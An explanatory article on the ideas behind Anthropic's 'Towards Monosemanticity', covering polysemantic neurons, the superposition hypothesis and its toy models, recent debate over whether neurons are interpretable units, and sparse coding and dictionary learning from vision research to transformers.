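# The ideas behind Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity": superposition and dictionary learning

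## Polysemantic neurons and the search for a better unit

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, is a paper from the AI company Anthropic on how to look inside a language model. The team took a very small model, with a single layer of 512 neurons, and split the activity of those neurons into several thousand components that people could interpret more easily than the neurons. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a few components at a time.

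Most of the ideas in *Towards Monosemanticity* were older. In 1996 the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a computer could learn to rebuild patches of photographs as sums of a few patterns from a larger stock. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Olshausen and colleagues applied the technique to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, September 2022) offered a theory of why networks might need to be broken down this way. Lee Sharkey and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders as a remedy for superposition in an interim report of December 2022. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied them to language models in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's paper came out on October 4.

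The problem behind the later works concerns neurons, and it takes a few terms to state.

### Neurons, features and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every block of the network reads from that list and adds to its values. Each block consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each token separately and contains the neurons.

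A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and puts the result through an activation function. In Anthropic's small model that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If x is the residual stream at some token, the activation of neuron i is

a_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),

where the weights w_i and the offset b_i come from training. The 512 activations for one token form the layer's activation vector. Each neuron also has one fixed output vector, and, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, the neuron adds its activation times that vector to the residual stream. None of this is difficult arithmetic. Anthropic made the point when it announced the 2023 paper: researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, and still do not know why it produces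 the behavior they see.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the use of Korean in a text. Elhage and colleagues found the word hard to define and considered three working definitions. They kept one in mind, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron.

The usual assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. Writing V for a word's vector, researchers found that

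V("king") − V("man") + V("woman") ≈ V("queen").

This works only if the step from male to female is roughly the same vector for royalty as for ordinary people, so that gender has its own direction. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear when every feature has a direction. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x_1 and x_2 and have directions W_1 and W_2, the activation vector is x_1W_1 + x_2W_2, with one more term for each additional feature. The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, but the activation vector has to be a sum of their directions weighted by their strengths.

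Linear operations make up most of a network's computation, which is one reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. Kenneth Li and colleagues found an apparent counterexample in a network they trained on moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to represent the board without using directions. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found the directions by testing whether a square held the current player's piece or the opponent's, instead of whether the piece was black or white. "Towards Monosemanticity" cites this exchange in support of the linear view, but the exchange also shows that whether a representation looks linear depends on which features researchers look for.

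Some layers have no neurons in the strict sense. If we multiply every word embedding by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that read the embeddings by the inverse of M, the model gives the same outputs as before. Every coordinate now holds a different number, so the old coordinates cannot have been special. Elhage and colleagues call this a non-privileged basis. The residual stream has one too, so it would not be surprising if one of its coordinates increased for unrelated reasons. The coordinates in an MLP layer form a privileged basis because ReLU acts on each one separately, and applying it before mixing the coordinates generally gives a different result from applying it after. It makes sense to ask whether a single coordinate is interpretable only in a privileged basis.

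Finding a neuron in an MLP layer that responds to several unrelated things is more surprising. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The vision network Inception v1 has one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In Anthropic's one-layer language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A neuron that fires for every make of car is broad rather than polysemantic, because "car" covers all its cases, whereas the language-model neuron could only be described by listing its cases. Whether the cases are unrelated is the observer's judgment, and a better-informed observer might find something they have in common.

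### Why the 2023 paper left neurons behind

The argument has three premises: understanding a network requires parts that make sense on their own, neurons are the obvious choice, and many neurons are polysemantic. If all three hold, analysis needs a different unit.

Bricken and colleagues support the first premise with the curse of dimensionality, in which the volume of the space of internal states grows exponentially with the size of the model. Even if each of 512 neurons were only ever on or off, the layer would have 2^512 possible states, a 155-digit number and far too many to examine one by one. If the layer can be split into parts that make sense on their own, researchers need only one description per part. The problem can be avoided in special cases. Anthropic researchers had earlier analyzed a one-layer network with attention and no MLP by rewriting its equations so that the hidden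 states dropped out. That method doesn't work once an ordinary MLP layer is added, which is why the team called their tiny transformer "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand."

Anthropic now relies less on this premise. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team historically focused on fully decomposing networks into interpretable components. The team now prioritizes work that could help safety within about 18 months and descriptions of a model's cognition at other levels of abstraction. The stated reasons are mostly about whether safety work can wait for a full decomposition, given urgent needs such as monitoring models that reason without writing their reasoning down. These reasons have little bearing on whether interpretable components exist.

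The second premise is easy to accept because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, each neuron has its own output vector, and many neurons in the early layers of Inception v1 detect simple things such as curves.

Even if the third premise is true, the conclusion might be avoided by training a network whose neurons each respond to a single feature from the start. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time trying this and gave up. They forced activations to be sparse, in some models so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a small calculation. Suppose every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each of which calls for a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability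 that the network assigned to the correct token.

- If the neuron fires only for A, the network is certain and right a quarter of the time. Otherwise it must divide its probability among three tokens, at a cost of ln 3. The average is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has two tokens left to choose between. The cost is ln 2, about 0.69.

The second arrangement has a lower loss, so training favors the ambiguous neuron. Polysemanticity can therefore occur without superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. "Towards Monosemanticity" proposes superposition as the main likely cause of polysemanticity. On the linear view, features are directions. If the neurons' own axes are the wrong directions, one can look for others that make better units.

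### The case for neurons in 2026

Two publications this year have challenged the third premise. In January Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and built a method for tracing a model's computations directly through its neurons. In October Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had worked on the early examples of polysemantic neurons, made a broader challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread those examples.

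Cammarata bases his main estimate on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activation in this kind of model can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and he counts the two ends, or "poles", separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Neurons looked much less interpretable in 2023. Bricken and colleagues scored them on a 14-point scale of interpretability, and the median score was zero. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

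Those figures aren't directly comparable, however, because the models, tools and criteria all changed between them. The 90% figure also isn't the share of neurons with a single meaning, because it counts poles. A neuron with one meaning at its positive end and an unrelated one at its negative end counts as two clean poles. Cammarata acknowledges that the share also depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and he offers the number as a rough guide. One neuron, for example, responds most strongly to the Titanic but also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

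He suggests that unlike things come to share a neuron through what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but the first and last look unrelated. That would make the mixture less arbitrary, but someone who sees only the final neuron would still need to discover this history to understand the grouping.

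Cammarata also went back to Inception v1, where almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable in the original. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to a news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The same summary includes skeptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, saw no significant change to the big picture. Cammarata conceded that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open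 question.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published some of the missing measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP layers called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model, its loss, or average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They then sorted each neuron's strong activations by their role in the network's computation. Most neurons had either a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, though they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

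They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, they simulated the neuron token by token where it fires strongly. Replacing the real activations with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, at least in the strong activations.

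It is less clear how far the sparsity result generalizes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% budget to 23 open models. In larger models, each token required a smaller share of the neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the count rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron were perfectly legible, a single prediction in the largest model would still involve hundreds of thousands of them. The reply does not test Cammarata's 90% figure. Another pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field set out to explain and anticipate problematic behavior in unexpected situations. By that standard, a neuron must do more than look clean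 on ordinary text.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship program, studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is compatible with all the 2023 paper's observations about inputs, since a neuron can fire in many unrelated contexts and still make the same contribution in each.

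The 2023 argument is weakest on this point. Showing that a neuron fires on a mixture of inputs is no longer enough to rule it out as a unit, and anyone who proposes a replacement has to show that it does better at some task. On present evidence, neurons and their proposed replacements are fairly evenly matched. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons, with no extra training, steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

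None of these studies re-examined the original model, so the observation about it still stands. That model had only 512 neurons to represent everything in a huge and varied body of text. Modern models have far more, and if a feature is something to which a large enough network devotes a neuron, larger models should have cleaner neurons. Cammarata's retrained vision networks are evidence against size being the whole explanation. They stayed legible across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. It is unknown whether a very small language model would behave the same way.

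Neurons that each represent one feature also wouldn't help interpret the residual stream, which has no neurons and no privileged basis. Researchers have to find its meaningful directions some other way.

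## Superposition: more features than neurons

The number of those directions partly determines how hard they are to find. A layer with 512 neurons has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the layer represented no more than 512 features, each could have one of these directions, and reading one feature would pick up nothing from the others. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some of their directions must overlap.

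Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the superposition hypothesis in *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on vision networks, to explain polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea further back, to research on words with several meanings, but they knew of no clear demonstration in a neural network until they gave one in their 2022 paper.

The number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a lower limit on the largest overlap, measured as the cosine of the angle between two directions. Among d directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) or more. For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions the limit is about 0.04, so interference between features can be quite faint. But interference adds up when many features are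 active at once, so the hypothesis also requires features to be sparse.

### The toy model

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues made up their own. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

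h = Wx

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction W_i that the network gives to feature i. The transpose of W maps back to the features, and b adds an offset to each. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)², averaged over inputs. The error includes the importance I_i because some features help a real network's predictions more than others.

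Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss then behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)².

The first sum, which Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit, falls as the network represents more features. The second, interference, grows as directions overlap. A linear network does best by using its m dimensions to represent the m most important features. Making the features rarer doesn't change this, because it shrinks both sums by the same factor.

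The ReLU changes the second sum. When only feature i is active, at full strength, its interference with feature j adds I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)² to the loss. A negative overlap now adds nothing, and a slightly negative offset b_j also removes the interference from small positive overlaps, though it weakens the real signal. If features are rare enough, most inputs with any active features have only one, so this case dominates the loss.

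### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two equally important features that must share a single number. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. The feature's average value is p/2, and its average square is p/3.

- **Drop one feature.** With W = [1, 0] the network stores the first feature perfectly. Its best guess for the second is the constant p/2, and the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4.
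- **Store both.** With W = [1, −1] and no offset, h = x_1 − x_2, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If at most one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active, which happens with probability p², each output is off by the smaller of the two values. The average square of that smaller value is 1/6, so the total cost is p²/3.

Storing both features gives a lower loss than dropping one whenever p is below 4/7. Dropping a feature adds to the loss every time that feature appears, while storing both adds to it only when the two appear together. At p = 0.05, the loss is about 0.0160 for dropping one and 0.0008 for storing both. Even a minor second feature is worth storing at this p, as long as it is at least 2.7% as important as the first.

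Without the ReLU, the weights [1, −1] give exactly twice the loss of dropping a feature, at every value of p, even with the best offsets. Shi and colleagues show that no linear readout of this code can recover more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. So a linear probe (a linear model trained to read a feature from activations) may score badly even when the feature is there.

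The 4/7 threshold compares only two fixed arrangements. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version of the problem without offsets and found a third kind of solution. When both features are common and important, both weights can be near 1/√2, so the network stores only the sum of the features. The loss is then p/3 − p²/4, the same as when the network drops one feature and uses the best guess for it, so the threshold doesn't change. Trained weights can also fall between these arrangements.

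### What the trained networks did

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

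A feature could be ignored, share a dimension or have its own, and the changes between these outcomes looked sharp, like phase changes in physics. The two-feature calculation suggests that this happens because the two losses cross as p falls, so a different arrangement becomes better. But McGrath found that the best weights change smoothly in some regions. Researchers at Redwood Research replicated the experiment and found that the boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions.

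The oddest results came from networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure how much of a dimension each feature had, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and one in an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Across a range of sparsities, the scores clustered at a few fractions, each matching a regular arrangement:

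| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how repelling charges spread out over a sphere. The triangle shows how superposition can fail. Shi and colleagues point out that when all three features are equally active, their directions cancel to zero. The network also stores zero when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

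To test whether a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them, Elhage and colleagues trained one with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, which could now be negative. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons if features don't share them, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. When features were always active, each neuron served one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and all of them were polysemantic when features were active 0.1% of the time. At intermediate levels, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic.

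The team also traced how some features shared neurons. In one pattern, a neuron reads feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of ½, then writes to their outputs with weights of ½ and 2. Each feature reaches its own output at the right size, but A also adds four times its value to B's output, while B adds only a quarter of its value to A's. A second neuron pushes B's output down whenever A would have raised it, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

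Later experiments suggest that whether a network computes in superposition depends heavily on the setup. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute that began when Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, apparently by computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage came from an accidental mixing of features in the task and disappeared without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the unmixed task. With squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, it spread each feature over five to seven shared neurons. Computation in superposition is therefore possible, but ordinary training doesn't always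 produce it, even when features are sparse.

### Do real networks do this?

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real networks. They thought a link to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a network fail) might too. They were much less certain about the geometric shapes and how they formed during training.

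"Toy Models of Superposition" argued that superposition occurs in real networks because the toy results fit known facts about neurons. For instance, Inception v1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer. This evidence now looks weaker, because the last layer of Cammarata's retrained version is clean of polysemantic neurons, although its features are presumably just as rare.

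Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45° to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both, even though the features don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found polysemantic neurons in networks with enough neurons for every feature, because the random starting weights happened to favor the same neuron for several features. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

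Language models provide some more direct evidence. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, which can read only a few neurons at a time, on seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They found many features represented by combinations of polysemantic neurons in early layers, and what seemed to be dedicated neurons for broader features of the context in middle layers.

Simple counting gives partial evidence of superposition in the residual stream. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, usually based on a vector with only a few thousand entries. If every token has its own output direction, many of these directions must overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses this overlap to predict how loss changes with model width. If the directions are spread out evenly, their squared overlaps average 1/m, where m is the number of entries in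 the vector, and the loss should fall in proportion to 1/m as the model gets wider. According to Shi and colleagues, a fit to open language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1. This is encouraging, but the analysis treats tokens as the features and examines only the output layer. It doesn't show whether the intermediate layers use superposition, and a similar exponent could have another cause.

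Controlled experiments also support the link between superposition and adversarial examples. In the toy networks, vulnerability to these examples more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) built small classifiers in which attacks exploited the overlaps between classes. When the network had a dimension for every class, all 1,000 attacks failed. It is unclear how much this explains about large networks, which may be vulnerable for other reasons.

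Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which extends the 2023 method to the large model Claude 3 Sonnet, concludes from the toy models only that superposition occurs in at least some situations.

One objection is that the main toy experiments used independent features, while real features tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues also tested correlated features. Those that occurred together took perpendicular directions where possible and neighboring ones otherwise, and they merged into one when space was very short. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses a more realistic test, in which the features are common words and each input records which of them appear in a passage of real text. As Shi and colleagues describe the results, overlap between correlated features can help because they contribute to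 each other's reconstruction, and their directions form clusters and rings like those researchers have seen in language models. Superposition still occurs with correlated features, but the interference between them is not purely noise.

A more serious objection is that some features may not be single directions. The survey cites language-model studies in which a quantity varies along a curved surface, or a concept takes up several dimensions. The number of features then depends partly on convention, since a curve can be described as one object or as many neighboring directions. The hypothesis allows a few such exceptions, because it only needs enough features to be directions, but nobody knows how common they are.

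Superposition is still a problem after someone has found the right features, because the connections between features overlap too. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) show this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, where the effective connection from feature i to feature j is W_j · W_i. This is usually nonzero when the features share dimensions, even if they have nothing to do with each other. They trained two copies of a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starts. The useful connections were clearly positive in both copies, while the accidental ones in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

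Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in 2023 when it compared how features in two small language models affected the output tokens. This is some evidence that those models used superposition, though Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the note's claims as preliminary and low-confidence. They also found that, for one feature in the 2023 model, which responds to base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), useful and accidental connections overlapped in size, so discarding the weak ones wouldn't be enough to separate them. They think this problem may be the main obstacle to explaining a network as a whole, rather than one output at a time.

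### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition:

- **Train networks that don't have it.** In the toy models it was enough to add an L1 penalty, a cost proportional to the sum of the absolute activations, though the loss went up. In a language model, where many features are extremely rare, they expected a large loss of performance.
- **Find the directions afterwards.** Researchers leave the network alone and look for an overcomplete set of directions that describes its activations. This can't harm the network, but nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and for a large model the computation is enormous.
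- **Combine the two.** Researchers reduce superposition somewhat during training, then look for the directions that remain. A small reduction should be nearly free, because a network that has settled on the best amount of superposition loses little from a slight change.

They thought the first approach might take less computation in mixture-of-experts models, where extra neurons add little. They predicted that such models would have less superposition, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this. Tigges and colleagues reported mostly single-role neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, which fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it without a comparable ordinary model.

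By 2023 Anthropic had given up on the first approach, less because of cost than because an ambiguous neuron can have a lower loss, as it did in the previous section's example with one neuron and four features. "Towards Monosemanticity" argues that this generalizes to networks too sparse for superposition, because the same calculation applies to each neuron when it fires.

The result depends on how the loss penalizes uncertainty. Suppose we score the same predictions by squared error instead. A neuron that fires for one feature leaves three equally likely tokens in three quarters of cases, giving an error of 2/3 in those cases and 1/2 on average. A neuron that fires for two features always leaves two equally likely tokens, so its error is also 1/2. The ambiguous neuron therefore has no advantage under squared error, but language models aren't trained on that loss.

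The example doesn't fully support Anthropic's conclusion that changes to the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. It has one neuron for four features, and the same trade-off wouldn't arise in a network with spare neurons. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer had already made toy networks monosemantic by changing how they initialized and trained them, in some cases with no apparent loss of performance. But Anthropic's attempts to make language models monosemantic had failed, and dictionary learning had the practical advantage of working on existing networks. It also let the team train the dictionary on squared error, which in this example gives no advantage to merging features.

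## Sparse coding and dictionary learning, from images to transformers

Dictionary learning comes from research on vision. In the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, each "simple cell" responds to a particular pattern of light and dark, its receptive field. By the 1990s physiologists had described these fields well. Each is localized (it covers a small part of the view), oriented (it favors edges or bars at one angle) and bandpass (it picks up detail within one range of sizes).

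In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether one principle could explain all three properties. They proposed that the cortex represents each scene using a small number of active cells from a large population. Several groups had already trained learning algorithms on photographs, but none had obtained a full set of patterns with these properties.

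### The 1996 model

Olshausen and Field treated a patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns:

I(x, y) = Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness at point (x, y), φ_i is a pattern called a "basis function", and the coefficient a_i is the amount of that pattern in the patch. Only the coefficients change from patch to patch. In the terms of the previous section, the basis functions are directions and the coefficients are feature strengths.

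Many different sets of patterns can rebuild the same patches. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular patterns that capture as much of the variance as possible. On photographs, its patterns spread over the whole patch, and most look nothing like receptive fields. Its patterns also look the same for random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as photographs, so it misses the structure that distinguishes edges from that noise.

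Olshausen and Field instead minimized a cost with two terms:

E = Σ_{x,y} [I(x, y) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y)]² + λ Σ_i S(a_i/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each coefficient. λ sets how much sparsity matters, and σ sets the scale. They tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²) for S, with similar results. The first gives the L1 penalty. All three give a smaller penalty when activity is concentrated in a few coefficients than when it is spread across many.

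Learning alternates between two steps:

1. **Infer the coefficients.** With the patterns fixed, the algorithm adjusts the coefficients for each patch until E almost stops falling.
2. **Update the patterns.** With the coefficients fixed, each φ_i moves a little in proportion to a_i times the remaining error, averaged over many patches. A pattern that was active when the sum missed something absorbs part of what was missing.

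Doubling a pattern and halving its coefficient gives the same image with a lower sparseness penalty, so the patterns could grow without limit. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting each pattern's length to keep the variance of its coefficient steady.

They first tested the algorithm on artificial images made of single pixels, striped gratings, or small overlapping striped patches. Starting from random patterns, it recovered these ingredients each time. They then took ten photographs of natural scenery in the American Northwest, filtered them to balance coarse and fine detail, and trained 192 basis functions on about 400,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Most of the functions became localized, oriented and bandpass, but they matched real cells only approximately. The average function covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency and was 1.3 times as long as it was wide, compared with about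 1.5 octaves and a ratio of 2 for simple cells.

Training also made the code sparser. The kurtosis of the coefficients, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, rose from 7 with random patterns to 20 after training. But 7 is already well above the kurtosis of a bell curve. The inference step makes coefficients fairly sparse even with random patterns, so sparsity alone is poor evidence that a dictionary has captured real structure in the data. Olshausen and Field had better evidence because they could compare their learned patterns with recordings from animals, but researchers who apply the method to a language model have no such recordings.

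The experiment showed that two goals, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are enough to produce patterns like those in the cortex, but not that the cortex learns this way. Olshausen and Field thought other algorithms based on similar principles might reach the same result, and their own didn't explain some properties of simple cells, such as sensitivity to the direction of motion.

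### Overcomplete codes and a reversal of roles

The 192 functions were fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch, although filtering had reduced the number of dimensions that mattered. The algorithm could also learn more functions than dimensions, and *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) focused on that case. Overcomplete functions have to overlap, and a sparse code uses only those needed for a given image. The coefficient of one function therefore depends on whether another fits the image better, which makes the response to the image slightly nonlinear. Olshausen and Field suggested that this might explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists had seen in simple cells.

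In the 1996 model, each coefficient of the sparse code stands for the activity of one neuron, and the image is the dense data to explain. Interpretability researchers reversed these roles, a difference that *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out in a footnote. When they apply the method to a language model, the neurons' activations take the place of the pixels, and the sparse code is hidden across them. A neuron that fires for both Korean and HTTP requests is therefore no more surprising than a pixel that is bright in many different photographs.

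The mathematics still applies after this reversal, but the biological evidence doesn't. Sparse coding's success with photographs gives no direct reason to think that a transformer's activations have a sparse code. The reasons to expect one are the superposition hypothesis, which led Elhage and colleagues to recommend looking for an overcomplete set of directions, and the observation that the features people have found in language models tend to be rare.

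### How sparsity chooses among codes

When there are more directions than dimensions, an activation vector has infinitely many codes. For example, take the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 in the plane. The point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, and it is also √2 times the third. More generally, (1 − t, 1 − t, √2 t) is a code for this point for any value of t.

| Code | L1 cost | Sum of squares |
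|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, √2) | 1.41 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | 1.71 | 1 |

The least-squares code, in the last row, uses all three directions because a squared penalty favors spreading activity across them. That penalty is the same for the first two codes. The L1 penalty selects the second code, which represents the point with a single direction.

The second code may be wrong. Suppose the first direction stands for the word "the" and the second for physics text, and the network really represents them separately. When both are present at strength 1, the true code is (1, 1, 0), but the L1 penalty favors a single feature for "the" in physics. The same error can occur when the strengths differ. At the point (1, 0.2), the true code (1, 0.2, 0) has an L1 norm of 1.2, while (0.8, 0, 0.28) has an L1 norm of 1.08. The penalty therefore selects the wrong code, even though both codes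 use two directions.

A dictionary learned from data will contain the third direction only if including that direction lowers the loss enough. A larger dictionary has more directions to spare for combinations. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. They had not expected this, and they concede that their L1 penalty may favor sparsity too strongly.

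"Towards Monosemanticity" still argues that the model itself has some features for a token in a particular context, such as "the" in physics text. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, its scores for the next token would be roughly the sum of two sets of preferences, one for words that follow "the" and one for words common in physics. A dedicated feature could make a sharper prediction. As evidence, the paper reports that a feature for "the" in machine learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier", while a broader one for mathematical prose promotes "denominator" and "theorem".

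These examples don't settle the question, because adding two separate sets of preferences would also favor words that suit both. Comparing directions would tell us more. If the penalty has merely merged two features, the combined direction should be close to a weighted sum of the two original directions, as it is in the plane. A feature that the network itself computes could point in a different direction.

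### When the dictionary is unknown

In the plane, we already knew the three directions. Finding a sparse code for known directions is the problem of compressed sensing, a field of signal processing. Suppose k of n possible features are active and we have m measurements, which in a language model are the activations of m neurons. For suitable directions, such as random ones, recovering the active features requires m to be of order k log(n/k). The number of measurements must grow in proportion to the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the ratio of possible features to active ones.

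With k = 20 active features, k log(n/k) is about 106 for n = 4,096 possible features and about 176 for n = 131,072, using natural logarithms. So 32 times as many possible features require only about 65% more measurements. The actual requirement is some multiple of these figures, so they don't prove that 512 neurons are enough in either case.

The directions must also be distinct enough that two different sparse codes cannot produce the same vector. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its review of the theory. It may be a problem in practice, because Bricken and colleagues found that related features had directions close together, which are harder to tell apart than random directions.

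Even with a known dictionary, finding the code with the fewest active features is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. There are about 7 × 10^53 ways to choose 20 features out of 4,096, far too many to check one by one. Matching pursuit, one practical shortcut, chooses the direction that best explains the data, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left. Other methods make the problem tractable by replacing the count of active features with the L1 penalty.

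A common algorithm for the L1 version is FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. If the columns of a matrix D are the directions and x is the activation vector, the basic step for non-negative coefficients is

a ← max(0, a + ηDᵀ(x − Da) − ηλ),

where η is the step size. The middle term changes the coefficients to reduce the reconstruction error. The last term subtracts the same amount from every coefficient, and the maximum sets any negative result to zero. FISTA speeds this up by using the previous step to extrapolate the next one.

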